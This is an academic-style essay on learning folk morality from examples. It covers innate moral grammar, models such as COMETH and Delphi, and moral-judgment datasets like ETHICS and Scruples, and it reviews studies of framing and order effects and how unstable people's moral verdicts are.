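The legal scholar John Mikhail proposed in the 2000s that people are born with a moral grammar, like the innate grammar that Noam Chomsky believed makes it possible to learn a language. In his account, when people hear about an act, they unconsciously work out what caused what, and whether the agent intended each effect as a goal, used it as a means or merely foresaw it. They then apply rules, including a ban on intentional battery and a version of the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect but not as a means. Mikhail's main evidence was that most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one, disapprove of throwing someone in front of it to save the five, and cannot explain the difference.

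If Mikhail is right, children need few examples because they never consider most of the possible rules. A machine would need the same restriction, so its designers would have to find out what the grammar is. But widespread agreement about trolley cases does not show that the rules are innate, since people everywhere might learn similar lessons from similar experiences. Rules about battery and side effects also don't cover gratitude or fair shares.

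In 2017 Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a model in which learners acquire more of the structure for themselves. It assumes that a moral theory is a way of weighing people's welfare, with weights that may depend on whether someone is a relative, a member of the same group or a stranger. The learner watches a few people make choices and infers how each of them weighs others. The model is called hierarchical because the learner also infers how people's weights tend to be distributed, which gives it expectations about people it has never met. The learner then shifts its own weights toward those of people it values, while trying to keep them consistent with its own feelings. This explains how a child could learn so much from a few examples, but only about how much different people's interests count. The modellers chose in advance to treat morality as a weighing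 of welfare, which leaves the learner no obvious way to judge a harmless lie wrong.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini followed up Dancy's suggestion that neural networks might show how to make moral judgments without explicit principles. In work published in 2006, Guarini trained small networks on short descriptions of people killing others or allowing them to die, each with a label for whether the act was acceptable. The networks could classify some new cases without being given a principle. Guarini argued, however, that principles best explain how people reclassify a case they have already judged. Guarini's later *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses similar networks to raise further doubts about Dancy's suggestion.

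These models are now mainly of historical interest, but every later system has also needed an assumption about how to generalize from its examples. In a neural network, the assumption is easy to overlook because it lies in the network's design and in how it encodes its inputs. For example, a network that encodes two acts in nearly the same way will tend to give them the same verdict.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied how a learner's sense of similarity affects how well it learns moral ratings. They collected people's moral ratings of short descriptions of acts, and judgments from people and language models about how similar the acts were. They then gave simulated learners different sets of similarity judgments and had them learn the ratings by trial and error, choosing among 10 of 50 acts at each step.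 Learners given similarity judgments closer to the human ones learned faster, chose fewer bad acts along the way, and did better on acts they had not tried.

Wynn and colleagues also show mathematically that a simplified learner's errors grow as its similarity judgments depart from people's. Misjudging how similar new acts are to the acts it learned from increases its errors more than misjudging how similar those earlier acts are to one another. Researchers can ask people how similar they find two acts, which partly meets Tsu's demand for a measure of similarity. This doesn't refute McDowell, since people may find two acts similar partly because they consider both wrong.

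### Learning moral contexts from 300 scenarios

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, tried to learn which circumstances change people's verdicts on an act. They wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying out of self-interest. They split 101 participants, mostly Spanish or French, into six groups. Each participant judged 50 scenarios as "blame", "neutral" or "support", so every scenario received about 17 verdicts. In one scenario, a farmer shot a stranger who was walking toward his barn late at night. Ten participants supported the farmer, four were neutral and three blamed him.

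Their system, COMETH, first uses a language model to reduce each scenario to its main action. It then goes through the scenarios for each action one at a time and groups those that drew similar verdicts. To decide whether a scenario belongs in an existing group, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]. Here p(v) is the share of people who gave verdict v on the scenario, q(v) is the corresponding share for the group, and the sum runs over the three verdicts. The divergence is zero if the shares match exactly. The scenario joins the group with the lowest divergence if that divergence is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new group. COMETH also merges groups that become nearly identical. For each action, it ended up with four to six groups, which Morlat and colleagues call moral contexts.

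COMETH predicts the verdict on a new scenario by using its description to assign it to a group. A language model reads the groups and lists five short features for each, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night", under instructions to avoid moral words like "unfair". It then marks each feature as present or absent in every scenario. COMETH learns a weight for each feature, scores a scenario against each group, and predicts the most common verdict in the highest-scoring group. Morlat and colleagues tested it by holding out two scenarios at a time and fitting the weights to the other 48. COMETH learns separate weights for each action, so the same feature can count differently for theft than for euthanasia.

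Its predictions matched the most common human verdict about 60 percent of the time. Morlat and colleagues report that the same language models averaged about 30 percent when asked directly for a verdict. Comparing against that average overstates the improvement, because the detailed results yield 30 percent only if replies in the wrong format count as mistakes, and the two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, gave many of these. Qwen 80B, the largest of the three, always answered in the right format, so its results, averaged over different wordings of the instructions, are the fairest comparison.

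| Action | Qwen asked directly | COMETH using Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH was much better on three of the actions and worse on the other three. It also had the advantage of learning from the participants' verdicts on 48 similar scenarios, while Qwen saw none. A stricter test would give Qwen the same verdicts, or compare COMETH with a rule that always gives the most common verdict for each action. All three language models are also far weaker than the best ones in late 2026.

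The language model seems to have read all 50 scenarios for an action, sorted by how people had judged them, before it listed the features, so the held-out scenarios were not entirely new. Many of the features for stealing, such as "firewood from neighbor" and "toys from peers", seem to describe just one scenario each. The model also marked features unreliably. For "A father steals food to feed his starving children", it marked "snacks from cafeteria", "from warehouses" and "winter essentials" as present.

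Most of COMETH's errors come from assigning a scenario to the wrong group based on its description. If it had always assigned scenarios to the right group, it would have predicted the most common verdict correctly about 90 percent of the time. Better features might prevent many of these errors. In a separate trial with 50 other scenarios about stealing, where GPT-4 supplied the features, COMETH's method chose the right group 82 percent of the time. Three standard machine learning methods using the same features did so between 40 and 54 percent of the time.

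The results are some evidence that verdicts follow a pattern in non-moral features, at least for killing and stealing. They are only weak evidence against McDowell because, although the features contain few moral words, the language model that chose them was in much the same position as someone who already has the concept. It had been trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it full of moral judgments, and had access to people's verdicts on the scenarios.

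### If nobody can write the pattern down

Suppose a future network could predict people's verdicts on new cases as well as their friends could, but nobody could state the principles behind its predictions. It would then be unclear whether folk morality was a theory in the sense moral functionalism requires, because Lewis's method applies to theories written as sentences, and a trained network doesn't contain any sentences.

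Treating the whole network as a single input clause would formally define "wrong" but would not explain why any act is wrong. Under this clause, an act is wrong if the network gives a certain output for its description. That is close to the complete list of acts and verdicts that both sides refuse to call a principle. The definition would also leave out the internal role and output clauses, which verdicts on separate cases don't reveal.

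Patterns that are hard to state exactly are less of a threat if they are rules with exceptions. Mark Lance and Margaret Little, who are sympathetic to particularism, hold that lying is wrong under normal conditions, and conditions may not be normal when a murderer is at the door or when deception is part of a game. Jackson and Pettit already say only that killing is "typically" wrong. A long list of such clauses would still be a theory, even if using it took judgment.

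A network whose pattern nobody can state would be little help in working out how folk morality would mature. When people revise their moral views, they usually appeal to a claim that others already accept, such as that one should not betray a friend. The network may predict every verdict that depends on this claim without containing anything that a person could quote, challenge or qualify. This fits Guarini's view that principles best explain how people revise a verdict. Researchers could retrain the network on the verdicts that people give after a long debate, but people would have to hold the debate first.

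## What do the large datasets of moral judgment record, and what do they leave out?

Three hundred scenarios may be enough to try out an idea about learning, but folk morality covers far more than six kinds of act. Since 2020, researchers have built much larger collections of moral judgments, either by paying people online to write and label short texts or by gathering verdicts already posted on internet forums. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented ETHICS, a test of how well language models predict widely shared judgments. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) catalogued everyday rules of conduct, and *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected an online community's votes on its members' quarrels. Some of this material went into the Commonsense Norm Bank, the training data for the Delphi system. *Investigating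 machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) describes both the dataset and the system.

| Dataset | Source of the cases | What people supplied | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Paid writers; Reddit posts | Labels such as "clearly wrong" or "reasonable" | Over 130,000 examples |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Titles of Reddit posts and advice columns; lines from short stories | Rules of conduct that a case brings to mind | 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations |
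| Scruples | Reddit posts about personal conflicts | Votes on who is in the wrong | 626,714 votes on 32,766 posts |
| Norm Bank | Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and two other datasets | Verdicts converted from the originals | 1.7 million items |

### The questions people answered

The commonsense part of ETHICS consists of first-person stories, and a model has to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have acted as they did. Paid workers wrote about 10,000 of these stories, each a sentence or two long. They wrote the stories in pairs, with the narrator doing something clearly wrong in one but not in the other. Another 11,000 stories are longer and come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

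The other four parts of ETHICS take their themes from moral philosophy. Workers wrote good and bad reasons for treating someone differently, claims about what people deserve, excuses for refusing a request, and duties that might come with a job. They also wrote stories to illustrate character traits. The part named after utilitarianism contains no moral verdicts, because workers only ranked experiences by how pleasant they would be for the person having them. For example, they ranked eating a sour apple above eating a laundry detergent pod.

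Forbes and colleagues collected rules instead of verdicts. They showed workers a one-line situation, such as "Punching a friend who stole from me", and asked for one to five "rules of thumb" that it suggested. The rules for this case included "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge." Workers then annotated each rule with details such as how good or bad the action was, whether it was legal, how many people would probably agree, and how much pressure people feel to do it or avoid it.

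The votes in Scruples come from the same Reddit forum as the longer ETHICS stories. Readers can vote that the post's author is in the wrong, that the other person is, that everyone is, that nobody is, or that they need more information. They blamed the other person in 54 percent of votes and the author in 30 percent. The votes record whom readers blame, which is not quite the same as a verdict on an act. In one post, the author had said "Sorry, not interested" to a salesperson and shut the door, and a friend thought this was rude. All seven voters blamed the salesperson. We can infer that they had no great objection to shutting the door, but they did not vote on that directly, and they had only the author's account.

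Lourie and colleagues also took 10,000 pairs of actions from the posts and asked paid workers which action in each pair was less ethical. One pair consisted of telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers who judged this pair thought the first action was worse.

### What happened to the contested cases

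Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a test with clear answers, so they removed contested cases. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and discarded workers' stories when other workers disagreed about the label. They kept a Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent of voters agreed. They separately set aside about 1,000 posts on which voters had split almost evenly, to test whether models could recognize disagreement. The models of 2020 did poorly, scoring between 56 and 69 where guessing would score 50.

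This is sensible for a test, but it makes a moral theory harder to recover. In the toy folk morality described earlier, the happiness set and the rules set agreed that it was wrong to kill someone for their wallet and disagreed about killing a bystander to save five people. A dataset without cases like the bystander would fit both sets. The filter has some justification, since the method of reflective equilibrium also begins with judgments that people hold confidently, but most of the adjusting in that method happens later, where confident judgments conflict with attractive principles.

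In Social Chemistry 101, a worker can write several conflicting rules for the same situation. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) used these rules to help explain the verdicts of 30 frequent commenters on the Reddit forum, but it reports that many situations had only a few rules, and that these mostly supported one side. The researchers had to create the opposing rules themselves by replacing words like "okay" with their opposites.

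Scruples preserves disagreement best, because Lourie and colleagues kept the full count of votes and trained models to predict it. They noticed that a prediction of 50 percent could mean either that the community is evenly split or that everyone will agree but the model can't predict on what. They therefore changed the last step of their models to produce a probability distribution over possible vote shares. Most of the probability lies near 50 percent when an even split is likely, and near 0 and 100 percent when agreement is likely but its direction is uncertain.

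Half the posts have eight votes or fewer, which limits what anyone can conclude about a single post. If a community is evenly divided between two verdicts, eight voters chosen at random will split six to two, or more unevenly, 29 percent of the time. Lourie and colleagues also selected the paid workers who compared actions partly by how well they agreed with others. This may have removed some disagreement, because someone with unusual moral views can look much like someone who isn't paying attention.

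Most of this information is lost in the Norm Bank, which labels each described act as good, bad or discretionary. "Discretionary" means that the choice is up to the individual. That is itself a moral opinion, and it differs from a split in which half the public thinks an act is wrong and the other half thinks it is a duty.

### What Delphi learned

Nearly nine-tenths of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry 101. Jiang and colleagues split each rule of thumb into an action and a verdict, so "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" became the action "running the blender at 5am" with the verdict "it's rude". They then created more items by adding the original situation as context, turning statements into questions, and varying the grammar and punctuation. This turned 365,000 annotations of rules into 1.5 million items, so the Norm Bank contains many more items than human judgments.

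Delphi is based on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Researchers had already trained a version of T5 on questions about everyday common sense, and Jiang and colleagues trained this version on the Norm Bank for about three days. The earlier training matters because many verdicts depend on facts such as what happens when a child touches an electric socket with a coin.

Delphi's accuracy was 92.8 percent on items it had not seen. Crowdworkers measured this by judging whether each of its answers to 1,000 items was plausible, which is an easier standard to meet than giving the most common verdict. When Jiang and colleagues scored answers automatically, they counted "good" and "discretionary" as the same, so a model could call a heroic rescue acceptable rather than good and still be marked correct.

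GPT-4, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 79.5 percent. The comparison doesn't quite support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that AI systems need explicit moral teaching, because Delphi had trained on items from the same source as the test, while GPT-4 was given no examples. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2 to 82.8 percent when given 30 examples, which suggests that much of the gap between Delphi and GPT-4 came from the lack of examples showing what kind of answer was expected. Delphi scored 93.2 percent after training on all the data and 86.9 percent after training on only 0.1 percent of it, fewer than 2,000 items. Most of what it needed must therefore have come from its earlier training on ordinary text.

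Delphi was good at adjusting its verdicts to context. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this. Adding a detail to a simple case always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and about three-quarters of the time by the same amount. This supports the claim that verdicts follow a pattern that a machine can learn and extend.

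Delphi made several kinds of mistakes. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of the resulting statements, and 6 percent of those about people described by their wealth or class. When they changed the wording to "should have the right", it rejected 0.2 percent overall. Perhaps Delphi had learned that poor people often lack these rights in practice, in which case some of the errors concerned the state of the world and not morality. It also classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find this offensive, and users of a public demonstration found that it gave wrong answers to queries like "mass genocide for greater good".

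Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi isn't ready to be an authoritative guide to anyone's decisions, and that they don't endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank, which come mainly from educated white Americans. They describe the project as a version of Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's verdicts on many cases and look for the pattern behind them. Rawls later expanded this into the method of reflective equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi doesn't complete it. Delphi lacks the step of correcting verdicts by principles, which folk morality would need to mature.

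### How well models do now

The first scores on ETHICS are now only of historical interest. In 2020 the best model averaged 71 percent on the ordinary test and 48 percent on a harder version made of examples that smaller models had got wrong. One model gave a 55 percent chance that advising "Lauren" to be sterilized to improve the gene pool was clearly wrong, but only a 46 percent chance when her name was "Ruth". Another rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident.

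The best models of late 2026 would probably have little trouble with clear-cut cases like these. But a high score on the old tests would be hard to interpret, because newer models may have trained on the published test items, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They also describe studies in which people compare moral judgments by humans and machines without knowing which is which. In several of these, people rated the machines' answers at least as highly as the humans', especially when the models were recent.

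Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further and judges that current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". It recommends that doubters try their own dilemmas on one of the best models. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the ratings. Both the opinion and the ratings reflect how good an answer seems to people now, which depends partly on how well it is written.

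### Which clauses the data bear on

Most items in these datasets attach a verdict to a described act. A verdict on one case is evidence about which input clauses of folk morality people accept, though it isn't itself a clause. The rules in Social Chemistry 101 look more like clauses. "It is unacceptable to injure a person" would work as an input clause with "typically" added. "It is bad to betray a friend" is less suitable, because calling something a betrayal is already close to condemning it.

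The datasets contain much less evidence about internal role clauses, which link moral terms to each other. A few rules of thumb connect two evaluative words, such as Forbes and colleagues' example that it is rude to be selfish. The claims about desert in ETHICS show when people think someone deserves something, but not whether they think an outcome is better when everyone gets what they deserve. None of the four datasets includes a direct question about whether the best act is always permissible.

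Some choices that were reasonable for other purposes removed evidence of this kind. Forbes and colleagues told workers not to write rules that only reversed another rule. Someone who had written that it is wrong to lie would therefore not add that it is good to tell the truth, though such pairs show how people connect "wrong" and "good". Jiang and colleagues later added opposites automatically, turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to reject the second statement. Anything Delphi learned from these pairs about "kind" and "rude" came from the researchers' conversion rules.

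Anyone who thinks action A is worse than B and B is worse than C should think A is worse than C. The comparisons in Scruples can't be used to check this logical structure directly, because no three actions are all compared with one another. Lourie and colleagues made the pairs by randomly matching up all the actions twice. If A is paired with B in the first round and B with C in the second, A and C can't be paired in either round, because A already has a partner in the first and C has one in the second.

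Combining people's answers can also destroy links they all accept. Suppose three people agree that someone is to blame for an act exactly when the act was wrong and there was no excuse for it. They then consider a particular case.

| | The act was wrong | There was no excuse | The person is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | no | no |
| Cal | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

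Each person is consistent, but the majority answers break a rule that everyone accepts. Christian List and Pettit published a general result of this kind in 2002, which Snoswell and colleagues cite. A system trained on the majority label for each question could learn that blame doesn't follow from unexcused wrongdoing, although no respondent thinks so. Researchers could avoid this by asking the same people linked questions and keeping each person's answers together.

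Researchers have done more to test whether language models are consistent than to find out which links people accept. In 2024 Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang compared models' answers to differently worded versions of a question and to related questions on the same topic. They found large models fairly consistent, though less so on controversial topics like euthanasia. Snoswell and colleagues, however, call the results of this literature as a whole "discouraging". Giving similar answers to similar questions is only a small part of mastering the internal role clauses, since a model could be perfectly consistent about euthanasia and still get wrong how fairness bears on what is best.

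Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system to make Delphi's verdicts more consistent. It breaks a case into parts, rewords it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version, along with verdicts based on ten general rules, such as one against killing. It then looks for the largest set of verdicts that don't conflict. This raised accuracy by 3.7 points on difficult queries from the public demonstration but lowered it by 2 points on the Norm Bank. The improvement shows that Delphi's separate verdicts were not always consistent. It also shows that logical links between verdicts can help identify the bad ones, though these links came from the researchers rather than the crowdworkers.

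Output clauses connect moral judgment to motivation and action. The nearest thing to evidence about them is the annotation of cultural pressure in Social Chemistry 101. Forbes and colleagues found that people usually feel strong pressure to do what is good and avoid what is bad, at least when nearly everyone agrees about it. But some acts are good or bad and still left to the individual, and others are morally neutral but socially expected. These annotations record workers' impressions of what society expects, whereas an output clause concerns what people do when they make such judgments themselves.

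The forums contain better material than the datasets took from them. Forbes and colleagues drew 32,000 titles from a forum where people confess things, many of which they presumably believed were wrong when they did them. In some Scruples posts, people who have not yet acted ask whether they would be in the wrong. Asking them later what they did after the forum voted would have given direct evidence of how moral judgment affects conduct.

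### Rules people recite and rules they use

Even a perfect record of the moral rules that people state would include truisms that play little part in how they apply moral words. Robinson calls these "epiphenomenal". For example, many people say that the mind is separate from the body, but this may have little to do with how they decide whether someone is angry. In ethics, a person might say that lying is always wrong and then help organize a surprise party without hesitation.

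The rules in Social Chemistry 101 are especially likely to include truisms of this sort, because Forbes and colleagues asked workers to explain the basics of social norms as they would to a five-year-old. Adults simplify their own beliefs about sharing and honesty when they explain them to small children. Most of the Norm Bank consists of these rules in another form, so much of what it appears to record as verdicts on cases is what people say about acts in general. The rules still reflect particular cases to some extent, since workers wrote each one in response to a specific situation, and some situations produced conflicting rules. But the workers did not have to decide which of the conflicting rules should take priority.

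Scruples is closer to practice because people on the forum use moral words to settle real quarrels. No researcher asked them the question, so their own theories about morality are less likely to distort what they say. ETHICS falls somewhere between the two, because workers judged cases but invented many of them to illustrate clear wrongdoing.

Language models show a similar gap between general statements and judgments about cases. In a 2024 experiment described in *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), Nunes and colleagues gave models two standard psychological tests, one on how much various moral concerns matter in general and the other on judging concrete violations. The models' answers were consistent within each test but conflicted between the two. We might expect this of a system that learned from both people's general statements and their verdicts on cases, though the wording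 of the tests or the models' later training could also explain it.

Social Chemistry 101 and Scruples draw on the same Reddit forum, so researchers could use them to measure the gap between the rules people state and the judgments they make. For posts that appear in both, researchers could check whether the rules workers stated in response predict how the forum voted. Rules that people often state but that never help to predict a vote would be good candidates for Robinson's epiphenomenal truisms.

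### Testing reasons as well as verdicts

Several groups have argued that tests of moral ability in AI should look beyond verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that all but one evaluated verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, and 27 tried to assess the quality of the reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues also complain that nearly all the test cases present the morally important facts already picked out, which they compare to doing 99 percent of the work for the model. An agent in the world would have to notice for itself that something morally significant was happening. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) begins to address this by testing whether models can identify the facts that matter and weigh them appropriately.

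In 2026 the philosopher Joshua May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities made a related case in the *Nature* paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. According to May's university, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they argue that existing tests do not establish moral competence, which takes more than plausible-sounding advice. They think proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well at scale. For example, someone deciding whether to let a model allocate organs for transplant would want to know why it gave its answers, because the next case may be unlike any in the test.

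Kierans and colleagues formalize this distinction as two problems. In the value problem, a model must predict P(j | q, π), the probability that a person from population π would give judgment j on moral question q. In the norm problem, it must produce a judgment on q and a justification that validly derives that judgment from the relevant facts and the principles of a given moral theory T. A model can solve either problem without solving the other. For example, it might predict exactly how much people care about harm and still fail to derive that a utilitarian would add up the harms to everyone, while a Kantian would refuse to use one person merely as a means of sparing the rest.

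By this standard, the large datasets address the value problem. But the norm problem also differs somewhat from the one a learner of folk morality faces, because it assumes that somebody has already written down the theory. The learner has to find T from the judgments and justifications of people who have never stated it in full. It would need to see which reasons people offer, which ones others accept, and which ones lead someone to withdraw a verdict.

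The Reddit forum is full of such exchanges, and Scruples leaves nearly all of them out. Readers vote in comments, often with an explanation, but Lourie and colleagues extracted only the vote. They also ignored replies to other comments, to make the votes more independent. Posters sometimes edit their posts in response to comments, and an edit might give away the result, so the researchers recovered the original text and discarded a post if they couldn't find it. These choices make the prediction task cleaner, but they also remove the parts of the record in which people were arguing and responding to argument.

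Collecting reasons has its own difficulties. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores models' reasoning against criteria specific to each scenario. Kierans and colleagues object that a model can get credit for mentioning a consideration without using it, and that the benchmark's adjustment for length rewards short answers that meet the criteria but show little reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that tested whether a model's stated justification actually led to its verdict.

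Mikhail's trolley cases suggest that the same doubt applies to people. If people often don't know why they judge as they do, a large collection of their stated reasons may contain many more recited truisms. Still, stated reasons matter for mature folk morality even when they don't explain a person's first verdict, because people respond to each other's stated reasons when they argue.

### The missing answer key

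*Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) argues that nobody could build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical, because there is no agreed standard of correctness. LaCroix and Luccioni think that researchers who try to build one assume without argument that there are objective moral facts (moral realism). They also think that researchers misuse moral dilemmas, including those in the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars. Philosophers designed such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions. A dilemma on which utilitarians and Kantians give opposite answers is useful for that purpose, but it does not suit a test that needs one right answer.

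LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to talk about values, because that naturally raises the question of whose values they are. Snoswell and colleagues also doubt that there is a usable standard of moral truth outside extreme cases, but they would replace it with a standard of reasonableness, which is roughly what people in a diverse society ask of each other. A reasonable agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes.

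The datasets' creators have a partial answer. Whatever the status of moral facts, it is a fact that seven people voted against the salesperson, and a prediction about such votes can be correct or incorrect. Lourie and colleagues describe their aim this way, as do Jiang and colleagues, who say they designed Delphi to predict people's judgments, not to prescribe moral truth. Hendrycks and colleagues are less careful, because they present their commonsense task as a test of knowledge of what should be, as opposed to what is, although the labels record what annotators and voters thought.

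Moral functionalists can agree with the critics that these labels are not the moral truth. If Jackson is right, the correct verdicts are those of mature folk morality, provided it settles them. Nobody has a list of those verdicts. Suppose debate and reflection would overturn 5 percent of the labels in a dataset of right and wrong acts. A model that matched every label would then be right 95 percent of the time. A model that was always right would score 95 percent on the test, the same as a model that disagreed with 5 percent of the labels by mistake.

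## Can mistakes in moral judgment be told apart from the morality behind them?

Some of the verdicts in any large dataset will be mistakes that mature folk morality would drop, but nothing in the dataset marks which ones. Linguists face a similar problem. Fluent speakers lose track of long sentences and choose the wrong verb, so a grammar that allowed everything they say would be a bad one. Chomsky therefore distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of the language, from performance, which also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. Anyone learning folk morality from verdicts needs the same distinction, to separate verdicts that are evidence of folk morality from slips in applying it.

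Moral mistakes are only partly like slips of speech. A speaker who hears their slip played back will usually correct it at once, but a moral judgment can be mistaken without being a slip. A father in 1850 who thought he ought to beat his children was probably applying a principle that he and his neighbours accepted, and the fault lay in that principle rather than in tiredness or distraction. Removing every slip, which is itself hard, would therefore give us an accurate account of present folk morality, including its bad principles.

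### Order and wording

Much of the evidence that people make such slips comes from experiments that vary something with no apparent moral importance. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. For example, 62 percent of them accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing the trolley cases in one order, and 46 percent after the other.

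Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely bad). One was Switch, where someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. The other was either Push, where someone pushes a hiker into its path, or Drop, where someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. The last column below gives the difference in standard deviations.

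| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

People rated Switch slightly bad, rather than slightly good, when they had just judged one of the other cases. The share who gave Push and Switch exactly the same rating was 24 percent when Switch came first and 45 percent when Push came first. The order of the cases affected philosophers, including specialists in ethics, as much as everyone else. This time, however, it had no clear effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect.

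The same participants also chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. When the options described how many people would die, 79 percent of the philosophers and 83 percent of the other academics chose the gamble. When equivalent options described how many would be saved, 32 percent of the philosophers and 43 percent of the other academics did. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that philosophers are open to such influences.

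Some of these answers may not be mistakes. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, it is reasonable to answer the two wordings differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have mattered just as much in the second scenario people saw, but people's answers to that scenario shifted toward those given under the opposite wording.

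The Experimental Philosophy Blog offers another explanation, which is harder to reconcile with the idea of slips. People may have stable intuitions that contradict one another, and the wording of a case may bring out one or another. If so, both answers come from competence and belong to folk morality as it stands, so cleaning the data would not remove the conflict.

The famous cases also exaggerate how easily moral judgments shift. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which researchers described the same options in positive or negative terms. In studies that compared separate groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, and 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If people would otherwise split evenly, an effect of 0.50 means that roughly 60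 percent approve under one wording and 40 percent under the other, while an effect of 0.22 means roughly 55 and 45 percent.

Joshua May argues that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute the estimate and argue that effects of that size would still be a problem. Counting only changed verdicts may also understate the problem because, as Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?*, framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition even when their verdict stays the same. Such changes would matter to a theory that gives some clauses more weight than others.

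### Answers that change from day to day

People also sometimes give different answers to the same question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99 percent of the time on three comparisons that nearly everyone agreed about, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three that divided the group.

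A later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients who differed in features such as life expectancy, number of children and past crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were less stable when they found the choice hard, when they considered more features, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer.

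Some of this looks like more than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and found that two models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Many participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tiring and taking shortcuts, or working out which features they cared about. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but they could not tell from people's choices which had happened, because nobody had asked the participants why they changed.

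### One case, two wordings

Suppose 100 people read a description of an act, and 70 of them call the act permissible. Another 100 read about the same act in different words, and 40 call it permissible. Some of these people are mistaken either way, but which ones depends on whether the act is really permissible.

| | Mistakes if the act is permissible | Mistakes if the act is impermissible |
|---|---|---|
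| First wording | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Second wording | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Total | 90 of 200 | 110 of 200 |

One theorist holds that the act is permissible, and that the first wording misleads 30 percent of people and the second 60 percent. Another holds that it is impermissible, and that the wordings mislead 70 percent and 40 percent. Both predict that each reader has a 70 percent chance of answering "permissible" to the first wording and a 40 percent chance to the second, so their theories fit the counts equally well. Asking another million people would not help, because both theorists would make the same predictions about them.

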